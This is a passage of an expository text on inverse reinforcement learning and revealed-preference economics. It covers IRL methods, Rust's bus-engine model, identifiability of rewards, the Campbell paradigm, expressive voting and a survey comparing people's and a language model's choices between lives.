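Ng and Russell began with the case where the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the person's entire policy, and the reward depends only on the state. Oh's university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives their condition on the reward from the definition of an optimal policy.

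Write *r* and *V* as lists with one entry per state, and let *P*π be the table of transition probabilities when the person follows their policy. Each state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so *V* = *r* + γ*P*π*V*, which gives

*V* = (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*r*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. If the policy is optimal, the person could not reach better states by switching to another action *a*, so *P*π*V* ≥ *P*ₐ*V* in every state. The reward of the current state drops out, because the person receives it whatever they do. Combining the two expressions gives

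(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*r* ≥ 0.

This is one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action, and any reward function that satisfies all of them explains the behaviour.

Usually, far too many reward functions satisfy the inequalities. For example, a man can be in a park or an office and can stay or move at each step. He stays whenever he is in the park and leaves whenever he is in the office. The inequalities then reduce to *r*(park) ≥ *r*(office). Rewards of 10 and 0 satisfy this, as do 1 and 0.99, and even 0 and 0, which would mean that he doesn't care where he is.

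Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the solutions. Their method limits the size of the rewards and picks the reward function under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. If the limits are −1 and 1 and the penalty is mild, the man in the example gets a reward of 1 for the park and −1 for the office. This gives the analyst a definite answer, but the man's behaviour is not evidence that he dislikes the office that much.

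Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, argues for first testing whether the person maximises anything at all, and then reporting the whole set of solutions instead of a single estimate. Ng and Russell's inequalities cannot provide that test, since a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any behaviour. Economists who study purchases rule out this trivial solution by assuming that people prefer more of each good to less. Afriat's theorem then gives an exact test. If a shopper's choices imply that she prefers one basket to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, no utility function that increases with each good fits her choices.

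### Maximum-entropy IRL

Real behaviour is rarely as consistent as the inequalities require. A driver who takes the motorway eight mornings out of ten and a back road on the other two satisfies them only if the two routes are equally good. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL in 2008 to deal with such variation.

The analyst describes each route by features, such as its length in minutes and its tolls, and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these. The model must reproduce the average features of the routes people took. Many probability distributions over routes do that. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is the most evenly spread, to avoid assuming more structure than the data require. When each action has only one possible result, the probability of each route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

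Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes and the back road 25. The driver's average is then 21 minutes, and the model matches it only if the motorway has a probability of 80%. As in the earlier example, this implies a reward gap of 1.39. The motorway saves five minutes, so each extra minute has a reward of −0.28. If two routes differ by ten minutes, the model predicts that the driver will take the faster one 94% of the time.

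With thousands of roads, a computer finds the weights by repeatedly adjusting a guess. It solves the MDP using the current weights and calculates the average features of the resulting behaviour. If people used more toll roads than predicted, it raises the weight on tolls, and it continues until the predicted averages match the observed ones. The final weights also make the observed choices most probable. The original method counted randomness in the results of people's actions as well as in the actions themselves, which biased it towards risk-taking when outcomes depend on luck. A later version counts only the randomness in the actions.

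Rawat and Rust report that the original method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data reserved for testing. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. The researchers report that the quality of recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%.

### Bayesian IRL

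Maximum-entropy IRL produces one set of weights, however little data there is. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian method represents the uncertainty about the reward function. The analyst assigns a prior probability to each possible reward function, calculates how likely each one makes the observed actions, and multiplies the two to get a posterior probability. Realistic problems have too many possible reward functions to list, so a computer draws a sample in which the more probable ones appear more often.

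Suppose the analyst starts out believing that the woman at the bridge values her time at either 6 or 18 dollars an hour, with equal probability. The ten-minute walk costs her 1 dollar of time at the lower figure and 3 dollars at the higher one, so walking instead of paying the 2-dollar toll either gains her 1 dollar or loses her 1 dollar. If her choices follow the logistic formula, with value measured in dollars, she walks with a probability of 73% in the first case and 27% in the second. After seeing her walk once, the analyst raises the probability of the 6-dollar figure from 50% to 73%. After three walks in a row, it reaches 95%.

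When data is scarce, the prior can greatly affect the inferred reward function. Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule gives the most probable reward function under the prior belief that most rewards are near zero. An analyst who uses that rule is therefore assuming something about what people value before seeing what they do.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists had worked on the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. In the best-known example, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust used about ten years of records to work out the costs that would make these decisions optimal.

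The state is the mileage since the last engine replacement. Keeping the engine means paying its running costs, which rise with mileage and include the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. Replacing it costs several thousand dollars but resets the mileage to zero. Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, although the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same threshold if mileage were all that mattered.

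Rust's explanation was that Zurcher knew things about each engine that the records left out. The model therefore adds an error to the value of each option, which Zurcher observes and the analyst does not. With the Gumbel errors described earlier, this gives the logistic formula again, but with *Q* in place of immediate value:

*P*(keep) = exp(*Q*(keep)) / [exp(*Q*(keep)) + exp(*Q*(replace))].

Before Zurcher sees the errors, and if they average zero, the value of being in the state is

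*V* = log[exp(*Q*(keep)) + exp(*Q*(replace))].

Maximum-entropy IRL reaches the same two formulas without any hidden information. It treats Zurcher as someone who chooses a probability *q* of keeping the engine and gets a bonus for unpredictability. He maximises

*q* × *Q*(keep) + (1 − *q*) × *Q*(replace) − *q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *Q*(keep) − *Q*(replace), which is the logistic formula. Putting that *q* back into the expression gives the same *V*. Since this month's *Q* depends on next month's *V* in the same way in both models, the models match over the whole series of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof, including the proof that the equations have only one solution. With the same reward and discount factor, the two models predict the same behaviour, so we could not distinguish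 them using any record of choices.

Rust's model and the maximum-entropy model interpret the variation in Zurcher's choices differently. Suppose keeping an engine has a *Q* of 2 and replacing it has a *Q* of 0. Zurcher keeps it 88% of the time, and *V* is 2.13, slightly more than the 2 he would get by always keeping it. In Rust's model, the extra 0.13 comes from replacing the engine in the months when Zurcher notices something wrong with it. In the maximum-entropy model, it is a bonus for unpredictability, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person would value unpredictability.

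Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, resembles the loop in maximum-entropy IRL. An inner step solves the MDP for a trial set of costs, and an outer step adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's decisions more probable. Zurcher told Rust what replacements cost, about $9,500 for newer buses and $7,500 for those from 1975, so Rust could express the other costs in dollars. Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though replacing them cost more, so Rust inferred that their running costs rise faster. But Rust could not tell from the records how much of the running cost was maintenance and how much was lost goodwill, so he estimated only the total.

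The estimates also depend on how far ahead Zurcher looked. If he considered only the current month, it would take different running costs to explain the same replacements. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, replicated Rust's estimates and the tests of whether Zurcher looked ahead. The evidence that he did is only moderate. The main test rejects the short-sighted model with a *p*-value between 0.05 and 0.08, depending on how the analyst processes the records.

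### When the person knows they are teaching

Zurcher was running a bus fleet, not trying to show anyone what he valued. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them may act differently. Cooperative IRL, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed in 2016, models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and updates these as it watches the person act, so the person has a reason to choose informative actions.

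In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips, without knowing by how much, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her own items are then worth 1.00, so she loses 0.04 on them but gains 3.2 from the robot's.

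To interpret this correctly, the robot has to know that she is teaching. Someone making items only for herself would make one of each only if she valued them exactly equally, whereas a teacher would do so whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55. But a robot that expects to be taught may infer too much from something a person did for convenience.

Cooperative IRL finds the best pair of strategies by treating the robot's beliefs as part of the state. This makes the game a single planning problem, which is hard to solve at any realistic size. The method also assumes that the person knows how the robot will interpret each action, but people who teach real machines often have to guess.

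### Different rewards, same behaviour

All of these methods face an identifiability problem, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices. Consider a woman who drives up to a viewpoint every Sunday. She may get a reward of 9 from the drive and nothing from the view. Or she may get nothing from the drive and a reward of 10 from the view, which she reaches one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the view is worth 9 to her when she sets out, so her incentive to go is the same in either case.

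The general form of this ambiguity is called reward shaping. Pick any number Φ(*s*) for each state and define a new reward

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − γ × (average of Φ(*s*′)).

The new reward adds Φ for the current state and subtracts the discounted Φ expected in the next state. Over time these terms cancel except for the first, so every *Q*(*s*, *a*) rises by Φ(*s*). Because the rise is the same for all actions in a state, the probabilities of the actions don't change. In the example, Φ is 10 at the viewpoint and zero at home. As Kang explains, economists have proved that the choice of Φ is the only ambiguity left if the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor and the person chooses by the logistic formula. The ambiguity is still large, because Φ can take any value in each state.

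Rawat and Rust show that a perfect fit to behaviour proves little. An analyst could set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function always reproduces the behaviour exactly, but it shows only that people like doing whatever they do.

The ambiguity is harmless for predicting more Sundays like the last ones, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose a landslide blocks the viewpoint and the road loops back home. A woman who enjoys the drive will still go, while one who wants the view will stay at home. Rawat and Rust warn of the same problem with self-driving cars. A reward function fitted to city driving may mix what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, and then produce bad driving in the countryside.

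A variant called adversarial IRL tries to separate the two parts during training. One network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and its score has one component for the reward and another for Φ. In one simulation, researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged robot after training. A robot trained to imitate the expert failed completely, while one trained on the separated reward learned to crawl. But Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions. Among other things, an action taken in a given state must always have the same result, and the reward must not depend on the action.

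### What other environments and other people add

The analyst could also tell which explanation is right after the landslide, because the two kinds of driver would then behave differently. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition under which two environments are enough to determine the reward. In each environment, the analyst can write the reward of every action in every state in terms of the observed choices and the unknown values of the states. The two expressions for each reward must be equal, because the reward is the same in both environments. With ten states and three actions, this gives 30 linear equations for 20 unknown values. The reward is determined, apart from a constant added to every reward, if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 19 (2|*S*| − 1 for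 |*S*| states).

Two people in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 who wants the view would value the trip at only 5 when setting out, but someone who enjoys the drive would value it at 9 however impatient they are. The comparison works only if both people have the same reward function. Birge, Li and Sun (2022), in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, point out that when shoppers' tastes differ, there may be no single utility function that fits all their purchases.

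Some rewards cannot be identified however many people the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any MDP with a variable that the person's actions do not affect, such as the weather or the stock market. A commuter may be happier on sunny days, but she cannot choose the weather, so this preference does not affect her choices. They also warn that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors, so the rank test can mislead an analyst who has only estimated the transition probabilities.

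Analysts usually observe behaviour in just one environment, so they make assumptions to get a unique answer. They may let the reward depend on only a few features, such as time and tolls, or fix the reward of one action in each state. In the bus problem, that action is replacing the engine. In a study of people reading serial fiction online, it was stopping reading, and its reward was fixed at zero.

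Kang calls fixing one action's reward a normalisation, not a restriction, because the model can still fit any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value makes the other actions' rewards wrong and can make predictions wrong when circumstances change. The two descriptions are compatible, as the driving example shows. An analyst who assumes that driving has a reward of zero will fit the Sunday trips perfectly, attribute them all to the view, and wrongly predict that a woman who enjoys driving will stay at home after the landslide. Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so an analyst can rely on them without knowing which function is correct.

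### Values and planning errors

So far, we have assumed that people choose well apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour alone can reveal both what someone values and how they go wrong. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if together they produce it.

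Without further assumptions, every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, since there is always some planner that connects them. The woman who walks to the free bridge fits all of these descriptions:

| Planner | Reward function | Why she walks |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | Saving 2 dollars is worth more than ten minutes | She wants to save the money |
| Always picks the worst action | Saving ten minutes is worth more than 2 dollars | She wants to save time and gets it wrong |
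| Walks whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything | Habit |

Watching her at other bridges wouldn't show which of the three descriptions is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what she would do in every situation, and all three descriptions still fit. Whatever a machine acting on her behalf does, there is a reward function compatible with her behaviour under which the machine's loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause.

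Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function generates the policy in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit explanation is nearly that simple, because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. A realistic account of her values and biases needs a longer program because it contains more information. It also has an opposite of almost the same length, in which the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner minimises reward instead of maximising it.

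This argument is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely. The result is strongest as an argument against the hope that a sufficiently powerful learner could work out human values from observation with no assumptions about people.

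A related forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts this with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, an engineer can use either one with the same practical results. Two sets of preferences can also lead to identical predictions, but a machine trying to satisfy one set would do the opposite of a machine trying to satisfy the other.

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour, and that designers have to build such assumptions into their systems. A weak assumption is enough to rule out the possibility that a woman always does the opposite of what she wants. It is much harder to decide whether a particular habit reflects a preference, a bias or, as with temptation, a conflict between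 two things the person wants.

### Assumptions about mistakes and beliefs

The most common assumption is that choices follow the logistic formula. This allows for occasional mistakes, but a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Suppose a commuter takes a road that is five minutes slower on nine days out of ten because she wrongly thinks it is faster. If time is the only feature in the model, maximum-entropy IRL assigns a reward of +0.44 to each extra minute, and a navigation system that used this estimate would favour slower roads.

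Researchers can instead include specific errors in the model, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the present, and estimate them together with the reward. This works to the extent that they have included the right errors. The commuter's error is a false belief, and most methods rule out false beliefs by assuming that people know the true probabilities of what will happen next, which economists call rational expectations. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a separate model of the environment, also rely on this assumption.

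Analysts can estimate beliefs from behaviour if they already know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game. The researchers inferred what players believed about their chances from the direction of each serve, and concluded that distorted beliefs led players to serve suboptimally. When neither the beliefs nor the reward is known, different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

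For the woman who walks to the free bridge, the upper limit on the value of her time is the money she expected to save divided by the extra time she expected the walk to take.

| What was true of her | Highest value of time that fits the walk |
|---|---|
| She knew that the toll was 2 dollars | 12 dollars an hour |
| She believed that the toll was 4 dollars | 24 dollars an hour |
| She knew the toll, but expected the walk to take only five extra minutes | 24 dollars an hour |
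| She knew the toll, and the view from the free bridge was worth 1 dollar to her | 18 dollars an hour |
| She did not know that the toll bridge existed | No limit |

Bayesian IRL can still make an analyst overconfident if he is sure of a wrong assumption about what the person believes. The earlier calculation assumed that she believed the toll was 2 dollars. After three walks, the probability that she values her time at 6 dollars an hour, rather than 18, was 95%. If she believed the toll was 4 dollars, walking was the better choice for her at either value, and the same three walks raise the probability to only 69%. More walks would make an analyst who assumed a 2-dollar toll even more overconfident.

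The analyst could ask her what she thought the toll was, or observe what she does when it changes. If a large sign is put up showing a new toll of 1 dollar and she starts to pay it, her time is probably worth at least 6 dollars an hour.

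## What costly choices reveal and what they hide

If both bridges were free, the woman and nearly everyone else would take the nearer one, however much they valued their time. The toll makes the choice informative because it separates people who would rather save ten minutes from people who would rather save 2 dollars. But the toll also makes the choice depend on things other than the value of time, since a woman with no money on her has to walk to the farther bridge even if she would gladly pay to save the ten minutes.

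### What a price adds

Suppose a gym asks its members whether they want access to a swimming pool and, separately, to a sauna. Most members like both, so if access is free, nearly everyone says yes to both. The gym then tries charging a fee for each.

Let *v* be what a facility is worth to a typical member and *c* the cost of saying yes, both in units of the noise in members' answers. With the same logistic noise as in the Bradley–Terry model,

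*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v* − *c*))).

If the pool is worth 4 and the sauna 2, the answers depend on the cost as follows.

| Cost | Yes to the pool | Yes to the sauna | Information per answer, pool | Information per answer, sauna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 88% | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.018 | 0.002 |

At no cost, the two facilities are ten percentage points apart, so they look almost equally popular. At a cost of 3, most members pay for the pool, but most refuse to pay for the sauna.

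The last two columns give *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a yes. This quantity, called the Fisher information, measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of *v*. With *n* answers, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). A hundred free answers about the pool give a standard error of 0.75, and a hundred answers at a cost of 3 reduce it to 0.23. The gym would need about 1,100 free answers to do as well.

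Information peaks at 0.25, when the cost equals the value and half the members say yes, then falls as the cost rises further. At a cost of 8, almost everyone refuses the pool, and each answer gives exactly as little information as an answer at a cost of zero. A gym that doesn't know roughly what its members would pay should therefore try several prices.

Varying the price also gives an exchange rate between fitted values and dollars. If each extra 10 dollars raises *c* by one, half the members will accept a price of 40 dollars for the pool, or 20 dollars for the sauna. These figures do not depend on how noisy the answers are. If members' errors doubled in size, the fitted value of the pool would fall from 4 to 2, but the fitted effect of 10 dollars would also fall, from 1 to 0.5, so the pool would still be worth 40 dollars. A reward model's scores lack this fixed reference because they are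 measured in units of noise.

The arithmetic requires only that members take the cost into account when they answer. A survey that asks them to imagine a fee can spread the answers out in the same way, although people may say yes to imaginary fees that they would refuse to pay. A real price both puts a trade-off into the question and gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Asking an annotator to pick one of two chatbot answers creates a trade-off but doesn't provide that reason.

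### Why a costly choice may not show what matters most

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that people may say relationships matter more to them than income and still choose better-paid jobs over more fulfilling ones. For example, a lawyer might say that time with her children matters most, then join a firm that pays more but keeps her at work until eight. Someone who trusts costly choices would conclude that she cares about money more than she admits. That may be right, but critics of this inference offer several other explanations.

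She may need the money. In the gym's formula, a 30-dollar fee might count as a cost of 1 for a rich member and 3 for a poor one. If the sauna is worth 2 to both, the rich member pays 73% of the time and the poor member 27%, and an analyst who ignored their incomes would conclude that the poor member cares less about saunas. The lawyer's debts could affect her choice of job in the same way. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a difference in supply, meaning how hard a good is to get, rather than a difference in taste. An elderly man who walks little may value a little more mobility very highly but have no way to get it.

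Economists who defend willingness to pay can accept this example. The poor member would rather keep the 30 dollars, and the gym's estimate correctly predicts that. The estimate misleads only when someone adds up dollars across people as if a dollar mattered equally to all of them, or assumes that a person who went without something did not want it.

A person may also regret the choice. Abdel Haq and colleagues mention people who believe that life is priceless but don't wear a seatbelt. A smoker might buy cigarettes every day and also pay for a course to help her quit. These choices conflict, and the prices alone can't show which a helpful machine should support.

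The lawyer may have given up evenings with her children for money only because she expected the money to do more for her than it will. In *Is Money Overrated?*, Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) propose a model in which people overestimate how much a rise in income will increase their satisfaction with life, and so give income too much weight in their decisions.

She may also have had no chance to choose what she wanted. Suppose every lawyer at the firm would get 8 if they all left at five, and 5 if they all stayed until eight. A lawyer who leaves early while the others stay looks uncommitted and gets only 2, and one who stays while the others leave gets 6. Once everyone stays late, nobody gains by leaving alone, and everyone's behaviour is consistent with liking long hours. Yet they would all prefer that everyone left at five, which none of them can bring about alone. Defenders of revealed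 preference reply that staying late shows only that a lawyer prefers 5 to 2. An analyst could estimate the value of an evening from choices that each lawyer does control, such as paying a cleaner to free up time, and then work out which arrangement she would prefer. That requires a model of her values and of the firm, which a record of her hours doesn't provide.

### Sen's argument from commitment

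The economist Amartya Sen (1977) went further than these objections, arguing in *Rational Fools* that even a well-informed, unconstrained and self-controlled person does not always choose what is best for her. He distinguished two ways of caring about others. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and stopping it makes you better off. If it does not make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment.

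Commitment matters because it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", a line that *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes from the essay. Suppose the lawyer sends a tenth of her salary to a brother she dislikes, because she believes she owes it to him. The payment is as costly and voluntary as any purchase, but an analyst who took it as evidence that supporting her brother makes her happy would misunderstand her.

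An economist can always say that someone who sends money out of duty prefers to send it, and include that sense of duty in her utility function. Sen objects that a single ranking then has to represent her interests, her ethics and her behaviour all at once. The economist John Harsanyi had already suggested giving each person two rankings, one ethical and one personal. Sen welcomed this, but pointed out that it doesn't determine what a person will do when the two conflict. Sen himself proposed a ranking of rankings. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian food more", for example, prefers one set of tastes to another, and may order the vegetarian dish for that reason while still liking lamb better.

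An observer who sees only the diner's order cannot tell whether she prefers vegetables or wishes that she did. According to Sen, evidence of commitment has to come partly from other sources, including introspection and discussion. A developer who wants to predict her next order can ignore the distinction, but one who is building an assistant to plan her meals would do better to ask her.

### Whether cheap behaviour tracks attitudes better

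Research on environmental behaviour suggests that costly choices can also reveal less about people's attitudes than low-cost ones. In *Green and Greenback*, Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) tested the "low-cost hypothesis", which predicts that concern for the environment affects behaviour less as the behaviour becomes more costly. Their survey of a random sample of 2,307 people in Germany supported it. If the hypothesis is right, how much someone recycles may be better evidence of their attitude to the environment than how much they fly.

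Wyss, Knoch and Berger (2022), in *When and how pro-environmental attitudes turn into behavior*, tested the hypothesis with real stakes. They asked 1,536 participants to each make 25 choices between a cash bonus and an option that paid nothing but caused no carbon emissions. In most sessions, the bonus ranged from 20 cents to a dollar and came with up to 20 pounds of carbon dioxide. Only one choice, drawn at random, took effect. The researchers bought and retired European emission permits depending on what participants chose, so the environmental consequences were real.

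Participants' scores on a questionnaire about the environment predicted their choices better when the bonus was small or the emissions were large. Participants who rated themselves higher on self-control also acted more in line with their attitudes. This fits the objection about temptation, since the bonus seems to have drawn some people away from a goal they held.

#### The Campbell paradigm

A rival school of psychologists disputes the low-cost hypothesis. They call their approach the Campbell paradigm, after Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1963 that people show how much they care about something by the obstacles they overcome for it. Kaiser, Arnold and Otto (2014), in *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily*, write the idea as

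log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − δ,

where *p* is the probability that a person does something, θ is the strength of their attitude and δ is the cost of doing it. This is the gym's formula with different letters. A stronger attitude makes up for a higher cost, and one extra unit of attitude raises the log odds by the same amount whether the behaviour is cheap or costly.

Kaiser and colleagues' main example is organ donation. About 90% of people are donors in countries where everyone is a donor unless they opt out, compared with about 10% where people have to opt in. If everyone had to send back a card with an answer, they expect that about 30% would agree. The log odds of being a donor are 2.2 for opting out, −0.8 for a required answer and −2.2 for opting in. If attitudes are the same everywhere, switching the default changes the cost by 4.4 units, even though opting in or out involves little more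 than posting a card. A machine would be badly wrong to take the 90% as enthusiasm for donation or the 10% as widespread opposition.

The low-cost hypothesis implies that attitudes should predict low-cost behaviour better than high-cost behaviour. In a pooled sample of 3,338 people, Kaiser and a colleague found no such difference. The correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.54, and cost did not affect it for behaviours that between 5% and 95% of people engaged in. *Applying the Campbell Paradigm to Travel Behavior* (Taube et al., 2023) also reports evidence from three studies that the effects of attitudes and costs on behaviour simply add together.

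#### Why both sides can find support

Some of this disagreement comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose the Campbell equation is exactly right, and one person's attitude to the environment has a strength of 1 while another's has a strength of 3.

| Cost of the behaviour | Weak attitude | Strong attitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
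| 5 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

A researcher who compared behaviours with costs of 2 and 5 would conclude that attitudes matter less when the cost is high, while one who compared costs of 0 and 2 would conclude the opposite. Best and Kroneberg (2014) argue that the literature contains two versions of the low-cost hypothesis, and that the simpler one follows from a standard model in which attitudes and costs have independent effects on the net benefit of acting. That version is compatible with the Campbell equation. The hypothesis conflicts with the equation only if high costs reduce the weight that people give to their attitudes. To test this, researchers have to look for a change in the log odds, because the curve alone can produce a change in the percentages.

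Neither side's results justify relying on a single question that is easy to answer. Kaiser and colleagues point out that opting in and not opting out are too few behaviours to measure anyone's attitude to organ donation. They recommend observing a set of behaviours, from easy ones that most people do to hard ones that few do, for the same reason that the gym should try several prices. The difficulty can be of any kind. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, include effort, time, money and the discomfort of breaking a social norm.

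Because the theory defines cost so broadly, it risks becoming circular. If a researcher infers a woman's strong attitude from her cycling to work, he cannot then use the attitude to explain her cycling. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this by measuring the attitude with one set of responses and using it to predict another. Before the 1984 presidential election, American voters had reported 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Kaiser and Wilson used these to predict which of the two candidates people later said they had voted for. Knowing the attitudes raised the share of correct predictions from 58% to 87%.

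Respondents gave up almost nothing to state those opinions, so such answers can predict behaviour well when a researcher collects many from each person. But the behaviour in this test was voting, which also requires little sacrifice compared with most other ways to act on an opinion.

### Voting as a way of expressing something

An election has serious consequences, but a single vote rarely changes them. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that an average voter in the 2008 American presidential election had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the result. By the earlier formula for opportunity cost, a voter who would be 10,000 dollars better off under one candidate loses, on average, less than a fiftieth of a cent by voting for the other.

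Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky built a theory of expressive voting on this fact in 1993. In their account, people get some satisfaction from supporting a cause, whether or not it wins, much as fans enjoy cheering for a team. They weigh this satisfaction against what they expect to lose by voting that way. When a vote is unlikely to change the result, the expected loss is almost zero, so people choose based on the satisfaction.

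The economist Gordon Tullock had described the consequences in a thought experiment. A group of people would not give 100 dollars to charity, but each would get 2 dollars' worth of satisfaction from supporting it. They vote on whether to tax everyone 100 dollars and donate the money. If each has a 1% chance of deciding the result, voting yes has an expected cost of 1 dollar, so they all vote yes. The tax passes, and each person pays 100 dollars they would not have given alone.

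Tyran and Wagner find that laboratory evidence for the theory is mixed. In one experiment with 104 subjects, those who voted chose a fair option over a selfish one more often when their votes were less likely to count. Tyran's own experiment with 220 subjects found no such effect overall. People tended to vote for a donation when they expected others to do so. A third experiment, with 418 subjects, found evidence of expressive voting, and also found that subjects tended to follow the majority and to support charities they thought important.

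A voter with nothing at stake has little reason to avoid mistakes, so a careless vote can look like an expression of the voter's beliefs. To tell the two apart, one group of researchers added an option that made other people worse off without benefiting the voter. Someone expressing a belief in fairness would not choose this option, but someone clicking at random sometimes would.

An annotator has even less at stake than a voter. She may endorse a tactful answer that urges the user to see a professional, even though she would want a blunt one if the problem were hers. Her pick then records which kind of answer she approves of. Whether that is a defect depends on what the developer wants to know. Tyran and Wagner note that expressive voting can produce generous policies that people would reject if they considered only their own money. It can also produce results that voters regret, as press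 reports suggested some people who voted for Brexit did.

### Priorities that no experiment can price

Experiments with real stakes cannot test some of the most important choices. For example, nobody can sell subjects an extra ten years of life. Economists have tried to infer what people would pay for longevity from the higher wages in dangerous jobs, but Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that these jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, that the people who take them are not typical, and that the calculation assumes workers can judge tiny changes in the risk of death, which people do poorly.

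They instead asked people to choose between whole lives. A research assistant wrote 28 short biographies covering each person's work, family, income, hobbies and death. The researchers then randomly varied details, including household income and an age at death between 60 and 90. They showed the stories in pairs to a broadly representative group of 2,907 Americans and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The participants made 29,748 choices. Chandra et al. (2025) explain in *Living Large or Long*, the survey's public registration, that this format does not require anyone to evaluate very small probabilities.

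The answers were noisy, even though the typical respondent spent more than two minutes on each pair. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life 74% of the time. The researchers model each answer as either a true preference or a coin flip. If 30% of answers are coin flips, both of a person's answers are true preferences, and therefore match, 49% of the time. In the other 51% of cases, the two answers match by chance half the time, which brings the total to the observed 74%. Two different people agreed on 61% of pairs. From these figures, the researchers estimate that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in a pair.

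Random answers weaken the apparent effects of income and longevity by the same proportion, so the ratio between them remains accurate. This ratio is the rate at which people would trade income for longevity. The survey therefore provides that rate without requiring respondents to give up either one, although nobody can check it by offering people the lives they chose.

The researchers also gave the pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A respondent's choice matched the model's about two thirds of the time, more often than it matched another respondent's, partly because the model's answers were more consistent. When the model answered without reasoning first, its choices gave longevity about 45% more weight relative to income than people's did, a difference within the margin of error. The order of the two stories also affected these choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in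 the opposite direction. When the model reasoned first, it matched individual choices slightly better but gave longevity more than twice as much weight as people did. A model that predicts which option people will pick can therefore still be wrong about how much of one good they would give up for another.

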